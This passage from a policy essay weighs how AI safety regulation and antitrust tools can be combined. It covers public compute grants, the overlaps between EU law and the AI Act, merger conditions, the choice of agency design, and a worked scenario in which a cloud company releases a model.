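A public operator can set conditions that no regulator can easily impose on a private cloud. It also knows how much computing power each user has used, so it doesn't have to rely on a developer's own report of how much a training run took.

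For small grants, a public compute operator would only need to check who the applicants are and what they plan to do. A thousand H100 chips running for 30 days at half speed perform about 1.3 × 10^24 operations, an eighth of the EU threshold of 10^25. A team would need about 7,800 chips to reach the threshold in a month, and the operator would see the request before training began. It could then require tests for dangerous capabilities, protection against theft and an advance decision about the weights, whatever the applicant's revenue.

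Metering would not detect someone who used a small compute grant to strip the safeguards from an open model. The operator could forbid this and exclude anyone it caught. Reading every researcher's code to enforce the ban would intrude on academic work for little gain, since anyone who wanted to strip the safeguards could rent a few chips elsewhere.

To keep the subsidy from flowing to incumbents, the rules should bar frontier labs and their affiliates from publicly funded computing time. They could still buy spare capacity at full price, up to a limit that fell each year. Like the falling cap in the Google search order, this limit would gradually reduce reliance on an easy arrangement, here by pushing operators to find smaller customers. Applicants need the same published criteria, deadlines and appeals as companies seeking a licence, and nobody on the selection committee should work for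 a company that competes with an applicant.

Testers need a guaranteed share of public compute. Five percent of a 75,000-chip site would be 3,750 chips, which is a lot for an evaluation group. Testers should also be able to publish their results without the operator's consent.

The hardest condition concerns the weights of publicly funded models. Antimonopoly supporters would want them open, so that no company could take a public investment private. Open weights are the right default, and Apertus shows that this can work. If a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, the operator could withhold the weights and offer access through an API on equal terms. An independent panel should decide whether to withhold them and review that decision every few months.

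## Ways to combine the two toolkits

A public operator can put safety tests and fair-access terms into one contract. Private companies usually face separate laws with separate enforcers, and obeying one can make it harder to obey another. The European Union has the most experience with this problem, because its competition rules for large platforms, its privacy law and its AI safety duties can all apply to the same company.

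### Three European laws for one company

| Law | Main test for coverage | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Markets Act (DMA) | €7.5 billion in yearly EU turnover or a €75 billion market value, plus 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU | European Commission |
| GDPR | Any use of personal data, whatever the company's size | National privacy regulators |
| AI Act, duties for systemic-risk models | Training above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | The Commission's AI Office |

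The DMA covers companies known as *gatekeepers*. Caffarra points out that the AI Act is based on expected risk, not market power. A start-up with a very large model therefore has safety duties but no duty to provide fair access.

The Commission enforces both the DMA and the AI Act's rules for models, but it may generally use information it gathers under the DMA only to enforce the DMA. The exceptions are for competition and privacy, and neither covers AI safety. Gatekeepers must report planned acquisitions in the digital sector, however small, and merger authorities may use those reports. Gatekeepers must also submit an audited description of how they profile consumers, which the Commission passes to the European Data Protection Board. In the other direction, the national authorities that supervise AI systems must report matters relevant to competition once a year, which is far too slow for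 a decision about releasing a model.

The GDPR and the DMA diverge most clearly on training data. A developer can often rely on legitimate interests to train on personal data under the GDPR, but the DMA requires a gatekeeper to get users' consent before combining personal data from two of its services. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists AI training among the activities this consent rule directly affects. Even if the Digital Omnibus made legitimate interests a firmer basis for training, a gatekeeper would still have to comply with the DMA.

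Sharing search data creates a different conflict, between helping rivals and protecting privacy. The DMA requires Google to anonymise personal data before rivals receive it. Rare queries are often the most useful to a rival, because it can learn to answer common ones from its own users' searches, but they are also the most likely to identify someone.

In October 2025 the Commission and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) published draft joint guidelines on the DMA and GDPR, which cover combining and moving personal data, according to the European Commission's *Commission and EDPB gather feedback on draft guidelines* (2025). More than 100 organisations and individuals responded, and in May 2026 a Commission spokesperson said the final text was expected by the end of the year, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission to publish guidelines on relationship between DMA and GDPR*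 (2026). The EDPB is also working with the AI Office on guidelines about the AI Act and data protection. Neither project covers how the DMA and the AI Act interact, where a duty to open access could conflict with a duty to restrict it.

### How courts divide overlapping powers

In 2019, Germany's competition authority ordered Facebook to stop combining users' data from different services without their consent. The authority treated a breach of privacy law as part of an abuse of market power. Facebook's owner, now Meta, replied that only privacy regulators could decide what the GDPR required.

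In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a competition authority may examine compliance with the GDPR when its own case requires it. The authority must first check whether a privacy regulator has already ruled on similar conduct, and it may not contradict that ruling. If the position is unclear, it must consult the privacy regulator and wait for a reply, but it may continue if none comes within a reasonable time.

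This is a good model for disputes between competition and safety authorities. Each authority still decides questions under its own law, and neither can block the other by staying silent. But "a reasonable time" is too vague for a model release, so a statute should specify the number of days.

In the 2025 case on Meta's AI training, the Cologne court had to decide whether putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set counted as combining data under the DMA. It provisionally thought not, because Meta was not linking a particular user's data across the two services. The court had no earlier judgment to follow, and the urgent procedure left no time to consult the Commission.

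Two authorities may also want to punish the same conduct. In a 2022 case about the Belgian postal company bpost, the Court of Justice allowed this if the law makes the double proceedings foreseeable, the authorities coordinate, and the combined penalties are proportionate.

### Duties that depend on size and danger

Some American proposals combine thresholds for company size and model scale. The AI Kill Switch Act, announced in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* (Office of Rep. Lieu), would require developers to be able to shut their models down. According to *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* (Tom's Hardware), it would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training computation cost more than $100 million. Defying an emergency shutdown order could cost $20 million a day.

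At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the bill's cost test is close to the threshold in California and New York. The revenue test is the weak part because a newly trained model has earned nothing. A developer's first model of this size could therefore be on sale for months before the duties began.

It would be better to let size and danger trigger different duties. The Center for American Progress made a related proposal for online services in 2021. As Lenhart and Ramzanali (2026), in *Annotated Bibliography*, summarise it, services of every size would face some basic prohibitions, and regulators' further powers would depend on whether a company was a gatekeeper. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test could identify the large AI developers. A combined scheme might look like this:

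| | Tests find no dangerous capability | Tests find a dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Small, independent developer** | Registration, if above the compute threshold | Safeguards and a possible block; the government pays for tests |
| **Large developer, or one a large company owns** | Registration; fair access to its infrastructure | Safeguards and a possible block; fair access among vetted users |

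A block would apply even to a small developer with little revenue, and a cloud company would still have duties to its customers even if its latest model were harmless.

### Supervised cooperation and conditional mergers

Antimonopoly writers doubt the labs' reasons for wanting to cooperate. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and recommends a structure for safety talks instead. Wimbish and Dayen's *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI's high spending could be the real reason for a slowdown.

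Public supervision would help whatever the companies' motive. The Defense Production Act already has a suitable procedure for companies that develop a voluntary agreement. The government announces each meeting at least seven days ahead, an official chairs it, the antitrust agencies attend, and someone keeps a verbatim transcript. Officials can close a meeting to protect secrets, but the antitrust agencies still receive the record.

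An industry-run body would need similar backing. Demis Hassabis modelled his proposal on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. Ramzanali and Lenhart explain that FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed and works under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Without such a statute and agency, an AI version would enforce only the industry's own standards.

Merger review could also bring the two aims together. In 2019, the Stigler Committee, a group of academics and other experts, proposed that a new digital regulator help the antitrust agencies with mergers. A merger bill in the 2021–22 U.S. Congress likewise called for giving other agencies with relevant expertise a stronger role. Lenhart and Ramzanali's bibliography describes no proposal that would make merger approval depend on both AI safety and access.

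There is a precedent in banking, where US regulators must consider both a merger's effect on competition and its risk to the stability of the financial system. If a cloud company wanted to buy a frontier lab, a similar law could require it to protect the lab's model weights, maintain outside evaluators' access, and rent computing power to the lab's rivals on equal terms.

The merger should have to pass both tests separately. Otherwise the companies could offer better security in return for permission to reduce competition. Promises about conduct are also easily broken. The Justice Department let Live Nation buy Ticketmaster in 2010 on condition that the merged company did not retaliate against venues that used other ticket sellers. In 2019 the department concluded that the company had repeatedly broken that promise, and extended the conditions. If an AI merger would be safe for competition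 only under constant supervision, blocking it is usually better.

### One agency or several

Ramzanali and Lenhart argue for a single agency because the frontier labs depend on cloud services, browsers, app stores and data brokers. Congress never addressed the problems in those markets, so rules for the labs alone would leave much of their power untouched. Brookings' *The Empty National AI Policy Framework* similarly argues that oversight must address power and competition as causes of AI's harms. The campaign group Public Knowledge wants one agency for both digital platforms and AI tools.

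Representative Ro Khanna's language often comes close to combining the two toolkits, but the powers reported so far in his proposal do not. In *AI for the People*, Khanna (2026) attacked the power of technology billionaires in April and called for platforms to let their users connect with people on other platforms. He also wanted a federal AI agency like those for nuclear energy and aviation, but he did not give it an antitrust role.

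Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act followed in September. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), drawing on coverage of the bill's summary, reports that an agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models, and independent auditors inside every lab would report directly to the agency. Self-improving models would be illegal until the agency had safeguards and approved the models. These are all safety powers. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) also describes a cabinet-level agency with only safety powers, although the announcement condemns "AI oligarchs".

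To keep a licensing agency from favouring incumbents, Congress could give it a competition mandate or require it to consult the FTC before it sets licence conditions.

The history of Khanna's two examples supports separate agencies. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974, partly because critics thought promotion had weakened safety. Congress removed the aviation regulator's duty to promote air travel in 1996, after a fatal airliner crash. The comparison is imperfect because keeping an industry competitive is different from promoting it. But an official who has to deliver both cheap access and safety may quietly sacrifice one for the other, and a company that captured a joint agency would weaken both kinds of oversight.

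*A Research Agenda to Inform Policy Design for a New Digital Regulator* (Lenhart and Ramzanali, 2026) does not settle how such an agency could resist capture or which of its privacy and competition powers would conflict. Separate authorities with a shared file, fixed deadlines and published disagreements would make those conflicts easier to see. Separate authorities also fit American politics better, since safety powers may come first. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would create a duty of care and a federal power to block models, while overriding state AI laws.

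### A cloud company's new model

Suppose a large cloud company rents computers to AI labs and also owns a lab that is about to release a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A safety regulator can block the model, and a competition authority enforces fair access to the computers.

| Stage | Who acts first | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Safety regulator | Planned computation, test results for the previous model, protection against theft |
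| During training | Competition authority | How the cloud company allots chips, and what it charges its own lab |
| Before release | Safety regulator | Results from assigned evaluators, with the safeguards on and off |
| At release | Competition authority | Who applied for access, whom the lab refused, and when |
| When an employer uses the model | Privacy and civil-rights regulators | How the employer uses it, and its results for different groups |

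The safety regulator acts first, before release, because nobody can undo an epidemic or the theft of a model. The competition authority should receive the main findings the same day so that it can prepare access terms without delaying the launch.

If the tests show that the model can find and exploit unknown software flaws, the safety regulator might let the lab sell a public version that refuses requests to do so, and limit the full version to vetted defenders. This staged access conflicts with the duty to serve every customer equally. To address the conflict, the safety regulator can set how many organisations may have the full version and what security they need, while the competition authority checks that the lab chooses fairly among qualified applicants.

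The staff who screen customers should report to the regulator and have no contact with the company's own lab about those customers, so that screening doesn't expose rival labs' plans.

Safety can also conflict with privacy. Investigators may need old conversations to trace an attacker, while a user may want the company to delete them. The company could keep only the conversations its systems flagged, for a fixed period, and use them solely for such investigations.

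### Safety as an excuse for monopoly

Antimonopoly lawyers could fairly object that the cloud company will exaggerate the danger to keep rivals out. If exclusive access to the full version earned the company's security business $40 million a month, six months of unjustified restriction would earn it $240 million.

A parity rule would remove most of that incentive by barring the lab's parent from selling anything the lab may not sell to qualified outsiders. The cloud company could still use the model to repair its own systems but could not build products with it. The restriction should also be temporary, like any other security exception to fair access.

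The rule is hard to enforce inside the company. Engineers could use the full version to write ordinary software or train the model's successor, and outsiders might never find out. Embedded evaluators could check the model's usage records, but the company would probably keep some advantage. A large advantage would be a reason to separate the lab from the cloud company.

### Access that is fair but unsafe

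The safety camp objects that a competition authority will force the lab to admit too many users. Suppose each organisation with the full version has an independent 1 percent chance a year of letting thieves use it. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then about 39 percent with 50 organisations (1 − 0.99^50) and about 87 percent with 200.

If a lab has 50 places and 200 qualified applicants, a court that ordered access for all 200 because they were equally qualified would more than double the risk. The competition authority should therefore have no power to raise the number of places. It can instead require the lab to rank applicants by how many people they protect, reserve some places for smaller organisations, or draw lots. Some good companies would unavoidably lose out.

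### Where the tools add up

| Tools | Relationship | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Structural separation and pre-deployment tests | Add up | A change of owner does not prevent a test |
| Impact assessments and capability tests | Add up | One covers how people use a system, the other what the model can do |
| Equal cloud terms and customer screening | Add up with safeguards | Screening must not reveal rivals' plans |
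| Fair access and staged release | Partly a choice | Fair selection cannot make limited places unlimited |
| Keeping labs independent and merging them to reduce racing | A choice | The same two labs cannot do both |
| Open weights and the power to withdraw a model | A choice | Nobody can recall published copies |

Most of the first three pairs could begin under separate laws, without waiting for a joint agency. For the last three, legislators need to specify in advance who decides and what happens if the authorities disagree. If a model fails its tests before an open release, the default should be to withhold the weights and review that decision on a fixed date. Two frontier labs that propose to merge should stay separate by default, because a shared limit on speed can reduce racing without putting both under one owner.
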